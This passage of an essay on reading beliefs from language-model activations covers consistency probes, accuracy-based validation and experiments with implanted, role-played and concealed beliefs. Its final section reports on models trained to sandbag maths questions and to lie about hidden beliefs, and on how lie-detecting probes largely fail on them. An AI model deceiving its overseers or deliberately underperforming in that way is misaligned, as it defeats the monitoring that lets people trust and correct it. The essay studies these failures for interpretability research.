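All of them favour extreme outputs, even the proposal in the last row, which doesn't explicitly reward confidence. It favours them because the sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so noise in the log-odds barely moves an extreme output but can move a middling one a lot. The Kullback–Leibler divergence puts extra weight on errors near 0 and 1, but not enough to cancel this effect.

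Hess and Levine say only that the incoherence term might be enough by itself. There is reason to doubt this, because their calculation holds the noise fixed as the output changes, but a probe can also shrink its weights to zero. This removes the noise completely, and the probe then outputs 0.5 for every input, which is perfectly coherent. The confidence term was included to prevent this trivial solution.

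So it is hard to get credences from this kind of training by adjusting the loss. Burns and colleagues listed calibrating the probabilities as future work. Farquhar and colleagues mention that Fry and colleagues (2023) modified CCS and made it more accurate, even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. This clustering also makes it hard to read the outputs as probabilities.

### Whether the sigmoid only chooses a scale

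Another approach uses training only to find the direction and works out the scale separately, but there may be no fact about which scale is right.

The sigmoid turns log-odds of z into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so its outputs for z and −z always sum to 1. If a sentence and its negation have log-odds of 2 and −2, the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12. If we triple the weights, they become 0.998 and 0.002, which still sum to 1. When a probe passes the negation test, the sum of 1 comes from the sigmoid, which the researchers chose. The model's activations account only for the two sentences falling at opposite positions along some direction.

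The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a similar problem about people in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Representation theorems in decision theory show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, she acts as though she had probabilistic credences and maximized expected utility. Zynda argues that this doesn't show her degrees of belief are probabilities, because a different kind of belief, combined with a different decision rule, would produce exactly the same choices.

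Ann has credence 0.7 in rain and considers a bet that wins 5 if it rains and loses 5 if it doesn't. She expects to gain 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, so she accepts. Bea stores her degrees of belief on a scale from 1 to 10, as 7.3 for rain and 3.7 for no rain. To decide, she subtracts 1 from each number, divides by 9, and weighs the outcomes as Ann does. Bea therefore accepts and refuses the same bets as Ann, although her numbers for a claim and its negation always sum to 11 rather than 1.

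A network could work like Bea, as in the earlier case of a layer that stores credences as their squares. A probe with a sigmoid might then output 0.7 and 0.3. We could say that the probe had read the model's credences, or that it had translated something non-probabilistic into probabilities.

I think the natural reply is that this doesn't matter much, because the same is true of temperature.

A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the choice of scale doesn't make its warmth any less real. But if the scale is a convention, a sum of 1 is partly a convention too, and we can't count it as evidence about the model when another choice of scale would have given 11.

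Some coherence properties don't depend on the scale of the probe's readings. If one sentence entails another, the first should get a reading no higher than the second's on any scale where larger numbers mean more belief. Two sentences that mean the same should get the same reading on every scale. Tests of entailment and equivalence are therefore better evidence than tests of whether readings sum to 1.

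Sums can still be informative when there are three or more possibilities. Suppose a model has credences of 0.5 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.3 in dry weather, and a probe has the right direction but weights twice as large as they should be. The probe outputs 0.50, 0.06 and 0.16, which sum to only 0.71 before rounding, although each output and the one for its negation still sum to 1. Halving the weights corrects the total. If a researcher scales the weights using a few such examples and the outputs for each of hundreds of others then sum to about 1, the choice of scale can't explain the result, because a single factor can't be adjusted to fit each example separately. If every example needs its own factor, the researcher is imposing the coherence.

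### Tests that could tell finding from imposing

Researchers can also test coherence on logical forms that were not part of a probe's training. For example, they can train a probe on negations alone and then check whether it rates "A and B" no higher than A. The closest published test seems to be by Bao and colleagues, but they trained their probes on labels and measured only how the probes ranked statements. There seems to be no published result for consistency probes. Burns and colleagues assume that such a probe would pass when they suggest using conjunctions to find the "no" group.

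Training a probe on random labels measures how much it can learn without help from the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, trained a probe to predict it, and compared the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a real task, such as identifying parts of speech. They called the gap the probe's selectivity, and found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. For CCS, one would train a probe to fit a random sorting of the questions and compare its loss with the ordinary probe's. If the capacity argument is right, both losses on LLaMA 30b would be near zero for the training pairs, so only the losses on new pairs could distinguish the two probes.

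Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar test, with the random label written into the text. They added the word "Banana" to the prompts for half of the film reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Both members of a pair got the same word, so a consistent probe had to combine it with the "positive" or "negative" ending, as in the animal example. On Chinchilla, every method that used no labels fell to 50% accuracy in classifying the reviews as positive or negative. PCA sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

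This failure differs from fitting noise, because the activations did contain the Banana–Shed distinction and the probes found it. No real dataset has such a blatant marker, but the experiment shows that a probe can find a real, coherent feature and still be useless for reading beliefs.

Shuffling the pairs would check whether coherence depends on the logical relation between the sentences. A researcher takes a trained probe and matches each plain sentence with the negation of a different sentence. No logical rule links the probe's readings for these two sentences, so a probe that follows their content should score much worse on coherence.

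There seems to be no published shuffling test of CCS, but the averages from the LLaMA experiment are enough to estimate the outcome. In layer 56, the outputs averaged 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so nearly all of them must have been close to 1 and 0 respectively. After shuffling, the loss could be at most about 0.034, still far below the 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. The probe's coherence therefore hardly depended on whether each sentence was paired with its own negation. In layer 52, where the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, shuffling would raise the loss from 0.013 to about 0.7. That probe would pass the test because its coherence did depend on the pairing, yet its accuracy was 50.2%.

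An untrained network has the same structure as the model but random weights, so it has learned nothing and can have no credences. If a probe gets results on new sentences that are as coherent from this network as from the trained model, the coherence comes from the probe or from the wording. Bao and colleagues ran this control on probes trained with labels, and their accuracy dropped almost to chance. A consistency probe might not drop so far, because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, and a probe with a hidden layer might still detect "not" and reach a low loss. Nobody appears to have published the result of this control for a consistency probe. Farquhar and colleagues included a different baseline, a probe with random weights on a trained model, following an earlier analysis by Fabien Roger.

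Researchers have done more to compare probes trained independently on the same data. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes for each experiment, identical except for their random starting weights. In the Banana–Shed test, these split into groups that had learned different things. They split again when the prompt described a character, Alice, who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's answer for texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. Roger had already built several different probes, all with low loss and high accuracy. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss, but this gives little reason to prefer one probe when others have nearly the same loss.

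But agreement between probes doesn't show that they have found a belief. When Farquhar and colleagues put Alice's opinion of each film review into the prompt, the CCS probes stopped disagreeing and consistently predicted her opinion. Their agreement showed only that this feature was much easier to find than the others.

Changing the wording is a stricter comparison, because a model's credence in a fact shouldn't depend on irrelevant phrasing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to read each question literally and avoid popular myths. Accuracy was higher with the instruction, especially for PCA. They count this against the methods, since a probe for knowledge shouldn't need the instruction. A defender could answer that the instruction is relevant, because CCS requires the model to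 be evaluating the truth of its input, and a warning about myths might well prompt it to do so. But we would then need some independent way of telling when a model is evaluating truth.

Schouten and Bloem avoid the random starting points by recasting CCS as an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that produces a set of perpendicular directions and a score for each. The score measures how consistently the two members of a pair take opposite values along that direction, adjusted so that directions with a large spread get no advantage. If several features satisfy the consistency condition, several directions should score well, whereas ordinary CCS would return one of them without indicating that there were others. A researcher would then know how many candidates there are, but would still have to find out which of them, if any, the model treats as its own view.

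## Why a test for truth is not a test for belief

If a probe accurately classifies sentences as true or false, that is evidence that the model's activations contain information about truth. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the technique, gives the usual reasoning that if a probe predicts a property well from a model's activations, the model has learned information relevant to that property. Accuracy is much weaker evidence that the probe reads the model's beliefs, since some of those are presumably false. This matters when several directions in the activations pass a coherence test, because an obvious way to choose among them is to pick the most accurate. Researchers usually validate probes by accuracy, even when they train them without labels. Burns and colleagues judged CCS this way, and so did Levinstein and Herrmann when they criticized it.

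### How accuracy ranks the wrong probe first

Suppose a model accepts 90 of 100 true claims and rejects the other 10. One probe reads the model's beliefs perfectly, and another reads the truth perfectly.

| Probe | Output for the 90 claims the model accepts | Output for the 10 claims it rejects | Accuracy | Agreement with the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-reader | True | False | 90% | 100% |
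| Truth-reader | True | True | 100% | 90% |

An experimenter who keeps the more accurate probe will discard the one that reads beliefs. If the model then honestly denies the 10 claims it rejects, the truth-reader will make each denial look like a lie. (A probe that outputs "true" for everything would also score 100% here. Adding the negation of each claim would expose it without changing the other two scores, provided the model accepts exactly one of each pair.)

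Looking for a probe that is only as accurate as the model wouldn't solve the problem. If the model is wrong about 10 of 100 claims, a probe that is wrong about the same 10 agrees with the model's beliefs on all 100, but a probe that is wrong about a different 10 agrees on only 80.

A probe can be more accurate than the model it reads, because the model may not use everything its activations contain. Suppose they contain both the model's own verdict and the textbook answer for each of 100 claims, and only the textbook answers are all correct. Training the probe on truth labels would then favour the textbook answers over the model's verdicts.

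A probe can even be accurate because the model is wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes. If a model made systematic errors on the training claims, a probe trained on correct labels could likewise learn to reverse those errors.

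The problem also affects credences. Suppose a model has credence 0.95 in each of 100 claims, of which only 70 are true. A probe that reports 0.95 for each claim has an average Brier penalty of about 0.27, while one that reports 0.7 has a penalty of 0.21. The second probe is also perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7 are true. But it has corrected the model's overconfidence, so it does not report the model's credences.

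### Azaria and Mitchell's probes and the negation test

Probes trained on labels have often fallen well short of reading the truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes on Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. To check whether a probe generalized, they trained it on five of their six topics, such as animals and inventions, and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the results as fairly impressive.

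They repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, adding 10,000 statements about capital cities and keeping the best of ten probes for each topic and layer. Accuracy on the topic left out of training ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, although the statements about capitals overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities. They then tested the probes on negated science statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

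| Layer | Plain science statements | Negated, after training on plain statements only | Negated, after training that included negated company statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes in the last column had also trained on the plain version of every science statement whose negation they were tested on. (The range of 40% to 60% in Herrmann and Levinstein's later summary is slightly kinder than these figures.)

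Scores of 37% to 41% on the negated statements suggest that the probes partly ignored the word "not". A probe that ignored it completely would give a negated sentence the same answer as the original, so it would be right about the negation only where it was wrong about the original. With 82% accuracy on plain statements, it would score about 18% on the negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One candidate is "true and contains no negation".

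However, a low score is as ambiguous as a high one. Suppose LLaMA 30b handled negation badly and accepted both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Even a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would do badly on the negated sentences. To decide whether the errors came from the probe or the model, we would have to know what the model believed about those sentences, which is what the probe was supposed to measure. Bao and colleagues found that probes carry over to negations in some larger models but not in Llama-2-7B, which gives some support to the idea that the errors came from the model.

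### Why labelled data hides the difference

We could try to avoid the problem by testing only claims that the model surely knows. Researchers who use labels already tend to test such claims, because people can only label claims that are settled enough to judge, and a large model has probably learned most of these.

If the model is right about every claim in the test, a method that perfectly reads the model's beliefs and one that perfectly tracks the truth both score 100%. If we add claims that the model gets wrong, the one that tracks the truth scores higher. A method that reads beliefs can therefore never beat one that perfectly tracks the truth on accuracy, whichever claims we choose.

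Settled claims also tend to be widely believed and easy to check, so checking a probe against labels, like checking its coherence, often fails to rule out that it detects one of these properties. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by whether they are standing on grass or sand. We can fix that classifier by training it on photos of cows on beaches. It is harder to collect labelled examples of true claims that nobody can verify, because someone has to verify a claim before labelling it.

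Bad labels can favor a probe that tracks some property other than truth. The science statements include "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is a common belief but not clearly true. If such a sentence is labeled "true", a probe for common belief will match the label, but a probe for truth may not.

### What it takes for a state to be wrong

A belief has to be the kind of thing that can be mistaken, and accuracy doesn't test for this. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the possibility of error one of three conditions for a model's activations to represent a property:

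- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding treats a successful probe as evidence for the information condition alone. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is the amount by which knowing h reduces our uncertainty about Z:

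I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, measured in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information h carries about Z. If half the sentences are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a log loss of 0.4 bits on new sentences indicates that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about truth.

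By this measure, the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about whether a stock will rise carry as much information as those of one who is always right. If rises and falls are equally likely, either uncle's prediction removes the full bit of uncertainty for anyone who knows how to interpret it. We therefore can't use information to determine whether a state represents a claim as true or false, only that the two cases differ.

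On the philosopher Fred Dretske's influential account, information can't be wrong. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes it, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. If smoke carries the information that there is a fire, then there is a fire, whereas a person who sees steam may wrongly believe there is one. Dretske still allowed for false representations, because he held that a state can represent something without carrying the information that it is so. We would have no reason to call a state a belief if, like the smoke, it could only ever match the facts.

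Harding includes misrepresentation because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. She imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, an experimenter would change the activation so that part-of-speech probes shift towards "noun" while probes for other properties read about the same. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If BERT didn't represent parts of speech at all, by contrast, its activations would carry no information about them.

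We could apply the same test to a model that denies that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If a probe reads the claim as false, and moving the activation towards "true" makes the model answer correctly, we have evidence that the model was mistaken. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would not help here, because it would already read the claim as true and there would be no false reading to correct.

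### Whether the misrepresentation condition is redundant

Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation condition redundant when the property is truth. Any state that marks claims as true or false could mark one of them wrongly, so every representation of truth meets the condition automatically. They add that testing whether the model uses the marks already involves switching them and seeing what happens to the output.

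This seems right about the condition as Harding words it, since she asks only that error be possible in principle. But the textbook trace also meets that condition. The trace would be wrong about a claim if the textbooks were, and an experimenter could switch it from true to false. The model's verdict differs from the trace in that it was actually "false" for the 10 true claims the model rejected. A probe can therefore read a state that is capable of error without recovering any of the model's errors. Harding's test is stricter than her condition because it starts from cases in which the model actually failed.

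Switching the marks doesn't provide this evidence either. If a model answers wrongly after an experimenter switches a state from true to false, the state affects the model's answers. But when the model made its own mistakes, the state may still have been true, and something later in the network may have caused the mistakes.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition for a different reason. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a task, so representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. Navigators, for example, can find their way by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. This is a good reason not to blame every failure on misrepresentation, but a probe for beliefs still has to recover the false ones. The argument also weakens the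 assumption that a successful model must have mostly true beliefs.

### Accuracy as a starting point

Herrmann and Levinstein rely on that assumption when they defend accuracy as one requirement among several. They argue that if we attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, many of those beliefs should be true, at least on matters the model is likely to know about. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but not that the speaker is right about monetary policy. Philosophers call this kind of assumption charity. Herrmann and Levinstein call the focus on true beliefs a pragmatic starting point, because once researchers can reliably identify true beliefs, they can extend the method to false ones.

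They also considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence. This requirement has some appeal because a developer could give a model terrible beliefs by controlling its training text. They rejected it because reasonableness is much harder to test. It is difficult to know which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

Accuracy works well for rejecting bad probes. If a model is right about 98 of 100 simple claims, a probe that is right about only 55 can agree with the model's beliefs on at most 57, so it isn't reading those beliefs. A probe that is right about 98 must agree with the model on at least 96, but it may still disagree on both of the claims the model gets wrong. The defence is therefore weakest in its planned extension to false beliefs. A probe can do well on simple claims by reading truth or common opinion,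 so its success there gives little indication of what it will read when the model is wrong.

### Evidence from retractions

To find out, researchers need claims that a model gets wrong and some other sign of what it believes. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used retractions, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then immediately takes it back without being asked.

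They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions that tend to produce errors, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" or "Name a child of Joe Jackson". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the first, they asked it separately where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to recognize each mistake. They then put the answer after the original question and let the model continue writing. On the questions about birthplace and profession, Llama3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. All three retracted fewer on the questions about celebrities' children.

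Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 examples from other question sets, half with correct answers and half with incorrect answers written by GPT-4-turbo, and applied them to the models' own answers. The selection of errors makes the possible results easy to distinguish:

| Llama's wrong answers | Truth-reader | Probe for what the model answers when asked separately | Probe for the model's judgement while answering |
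|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted (26%) | Low | Low | Low |
| Not retracted (74%) | Low | Low | High |

The last column is based on the assumption that a model retracts the answers it judges to be wrong. The readings fitted this column best: they separated retracted answers from the rest much better than they separated right answers from wrong ones, even though the probes were trained only on correctness labels. Measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well. Yang and Jia conclude that probes trained on truth may capture a model's own momentary judgement. Under the usual validation, which checks readings against correctness, these readings would have counted as a poor result.

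A probe trained on truth labels could learn to read the model's judgement instead of the truth, because the two probably agreed on most of the training questions. The questions the models got wrong then showed which one the probe was reading. This is a better design than looking for a probe with perfect accuracy, because it doesn't penalize a probe for registering a false belief.

Yang and Jia also tested whether the direction influences what the models write. They subtracted the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones, then added or subtracted the resulting vector at the last token of each new answer. Subtracting it, which pushes the activations towards "incorrect", made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, while adding it almost eliminated retractions. In one version, they added the word "is" after the answer so that Llama could not stop there.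 Steering it towards "incorrect" then made it retract 97% of its wrong answers about birthplace and profession, but about half of the answers it retracted were right. We would expect this if steering changed the model's judgement without giving it new knowledge.

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama to reject its wrong answers and confirm its right ones. It then retracted 85% of its wrong answers about birthplace and profession, and the original probes, which they had not retrained, predicted correctness better than before. Since only the model had changed, the probes' accuracy must have depended on something in the model that matched the facts more closely after training.

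The direction might still represent something narrower than belief, such as a tendency to deny what the model has just written. When Yang and Jia steered Olmo too strongly, it often followed an answer with "Nope", and steering Llama at too many layers made it write "nor". They chose gentler settings that kept the text natural, and the models then tended to add details such as a person's birthplace, which looks more like checking an answer than merely denying it. In a set of mathematics problems where Llama had made a mistake partway through, steering it at the mistake led to the right final answer 20% of the time, but a model that retracts for any reason gets another chance to be right.

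When a model's responses conflict, it is also debatable which one expresses its belief. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* treats the answer a model otherwise gives as its belief. By that standard, a model that names another city when asked where Clinton was born never believed she was born in New York, and a probe that rates the answer "Hillary Clinton" as correct has misread the model. Yang and Jia instead distinguish stored knowledge from momentary belief. People, too, sometimes blurt out an answer they would reject after a moment's thought, and it isn't obvious what they believed as they spoke. A probe can't match both standards where they conflict, so the experimenter has to decide which one to test it against.

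These experiments used labelled training data, so they don't show whether a consistency probe would find the same direction. The main experiments were on small models, although Yang and Jia report that the probing results also held for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They excluded reasoning models, which often retract. A cleaner test would use models whose false or concealed beliefs the experimenter can establish independently. Cooney found that existing activation probes did much worse on models of this kind than on models that had only been prompted to lie.

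## Experiments on models with implanted, acted or concealed beliefs

Yang and Jia tested probes on mistakes that models happened to make. Other researchers create the conflict deliberately. They train or prompt a model so that the truth, its belief and its statements no longer agree, and then check which of the three a probe follows. Two examples show what to look for:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Does the model assert it? |
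|---|---|---|---|
| "Cakes are usually baked at 450°F", after training on documents that say so | No | Yes, if the training worked | Yes |
| "The earth is flat", from a model playing a flat-earther | No | No, if it is only acting | Yes |

A probe for belief should rate the implanted sentence about cakes as true and the acted sentence about the earth as false. A probe for truth should rate both as false, and a probe for assertion should rate both as true. Identifying a probe for belief therefore takes both kinds of experiment, because an implanted fact can't distinguish belief from assertion and acting can't distinguish belief from truth.

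These experiments rest on assumptions about what the model believes, so each one also needs evidence of those beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. Nearly all of the experiments used probes trained on labels, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about consistency probes.

### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make language models accept false claims and then measured how deeply the models held them. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 24 claims, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, to the obvious falsehood that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their most successful method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented documents that presented the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared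 this with a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and with direct edits to the model's weights.

The researchers looked for evidence of belief in the models' behaviour. They asked a model given the cake claim to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend the claim over four turns against another model that pointed out contradictions. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet classified each response as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. The fine-tuned models used and defended most of the claims, except for some of the most absurd. The prompted models also used the claims but often gave them up when challenged. The direct edits mostly failed to carry over to related tasks.

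Slocum and colleagues then trained a linear probe on 200 labelled general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. After fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had displaced as false, the opposite of what a probe for truth would do. The most absurd claims were again the exception. But the persuasive prompts affected the probe in much the same way, even though the prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged. Either these models believed the claims until then, as people sometimes do, or the probe was detecting what the context presented as true.

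In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe on truth labels for 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic. These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five false claims about earlier events.

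One direction therefore marks many implanted falsehoods as true, and another marks them as false. I think the adversarial direction is less likely to represent the model's belief. Its training labels marked the implanted falsehoods as false whether or not the model believed them, so it could use any trace that set them apart, even in a model that sincerely believed all 20. A probe that only detected invented documents would get the true implants wrong, so including them guards against one such trace. However, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used another quirk of these documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. They point out that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. They also found that the probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This is better evidence that the model did not believe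 the falsehoods, because treating a claim as hypothetical falls short of believing it.

The standard direction, which the researchers found without using the implanted claims, fits the behaviour of the fine-tuned models well but fits the prompted models badly. For some claims, a model may not have a single belief. For example, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

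The two results also come from models of different sizes, one with a single implant and the other with 40. A better test would find both directions in the same model and move its activations along each. If moving along the standard direction changed the oven code and moving along the adversarial one did not, that would be good evidence that the standard direction represents the belief the model acts on.

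Consistency training couldn't determine which direction reads the model's credences. Where each direction works, it gives opposite values to the implanted claim and the fact it displaced, so both directions satisfy the loss. Training would favour whichever direction separated the pairs more widely.

### Acted beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B as they played 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. It compared false statements that a character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. It used linear probes trained on 1,600 ordinary statements labelled true or false, and scaled the probe scores so that falsehoods averaged 0 and truths averaged 1.

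A system prompt made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but it changed the probe's readings very little. Fine-tuning had more varied effects. The table shows, for Llama, how far the probe's reading of the relevant falsehoods shifted, how often the model defended such falsehoods when challenged, and how often it relied on them in later reasoning.

| Training | Shift in reading | Defended | Relied on |
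|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, which trains a character's voice and worldview more deeply | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model malicious more generally. The researchers measured it on different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

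The model given 300 in-character answers mostly behaved like an actor. It spoke as the character but retracted the character's false claims under mild pressure, often without dropping the role, and the probe's readings hardly changed. The results for Open Character Training are harder to interpret. It made the model defend falsehoods about as often as emergent misalignment did, but the probe's reading shifted less than half as much. Either the probe failed to detect part of a real change in belief, or the model had learned to defend claims it did not believe.

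The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it defines a model's beliefs as a combination of probe readings and the model's behavior. This is a reasonable working definition, but it can't be used to validate the probes because it includes their readings. The study does compare probe readings with behavior for individual statements. Within a persona, the correlation between a statement's reading and whether the model defended it was 0.21. The model defended about 7% of statements whose readings were one standard deviation below the mean, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

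The probe also seems to respond to something besides truth and belief. After the model was trained on answers in character, the probe's scores for falsehoods that a character would have accepted averaged 0.43. Training had raised these scores by only 0.05, so they must have started near 0.38, far above the score of 0 for ordinary falsehoods. Outdated science often sounds plausible, so the probe may partly be tracking likelihood.

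Even so, the two experiments together are encouraging for probes trained on labels. Both used Llama 3.3 70B as the base model. The probes mostly classified implanted facts as true after extensive fine-tuning, and their readings changed little when the model was only acting a part, as we would expect from probes for belief. The exception was the persuasive prompts, which reversed the probe's readings although the model's commitment was shallow, perhaps because those prompts asserted a claim, whereas a persona prompt mainly describes who is speaking.

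### Belief as what the default assistant says

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty by defining a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They established this belief by asking each question five times with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". An answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can mislead a user whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

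The experiment excluded every question on which the assistant's answer differed from the truth, so it can show whether a persona misleads a probe, but not whether the probe would recover a false belief. Including questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would have tested that too.

The reported scores are AUROCs, the ranking measure that Bao and colleagues used. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. Here the probe should rank answers that agree with the default belief above answers that contradict it.

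At first, all the honest answers followed the assistant prompt and all the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both kinds of answer after the persona prompt. They also tested whether probes detect obedience rather than truth. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

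| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Both answers after the persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (their new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

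The earlier probes in the table nearly always ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that didn't. The new probe was trained on labels that matched the truth when truth and obedience conflicted, and it generalized well to the personas. But this training also makes the probe more likely to be a good truth detector, which the test cannot distinguish from a belief detector.

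Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

The definition also assumes that the default assistant is honest. If a developer had trained it to deny something it believed, all five answers would be the same denial.

### Concealed beliefs

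Cooney studied 13 models of that kind, which give false answers in their ordinary assistant persona. The models were built from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and they reason in writing before they answer. Each has one of seven hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions in English or assuming that the user is female, and denies it when asked.

The evidence that the models hold these beliefs comes mainly from their written reasoning. For example, a model asked whether it believes the user is male or female reasons that it knows she is female and should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information. Cooney kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. As a further check, the models with beliefs about gender received new tasks that depended on the user's gender without mentioning it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French,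 where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%.

Belief and truth are unusually well separated in these models. Nothing in the conversation indicates the user's gender, so the model's reply that it has no information about this is arguably true. The reply still counts as a lie because the model apparently believes otherwise, and a truth detector could miss the lie by rating the reply as true.

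Cooney tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) reads activations from the model's reply. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies. Chance is 0.5.

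| Detector | Balanced accuracy, models prompted to lie | Balanced accuracy, models trained to conceal | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers trained all three on labels, so we can infer little directly from the drop about consistency probes, except that success on prompted lies is a poor guide to success on concealed beliefs.

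AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest replies about three times in four, but the threshold for calling a reply a lie was in the wrong place. Cooney had set it so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The activations therefore contained more of the relevant information than the accuracy of 0.52 suggests.

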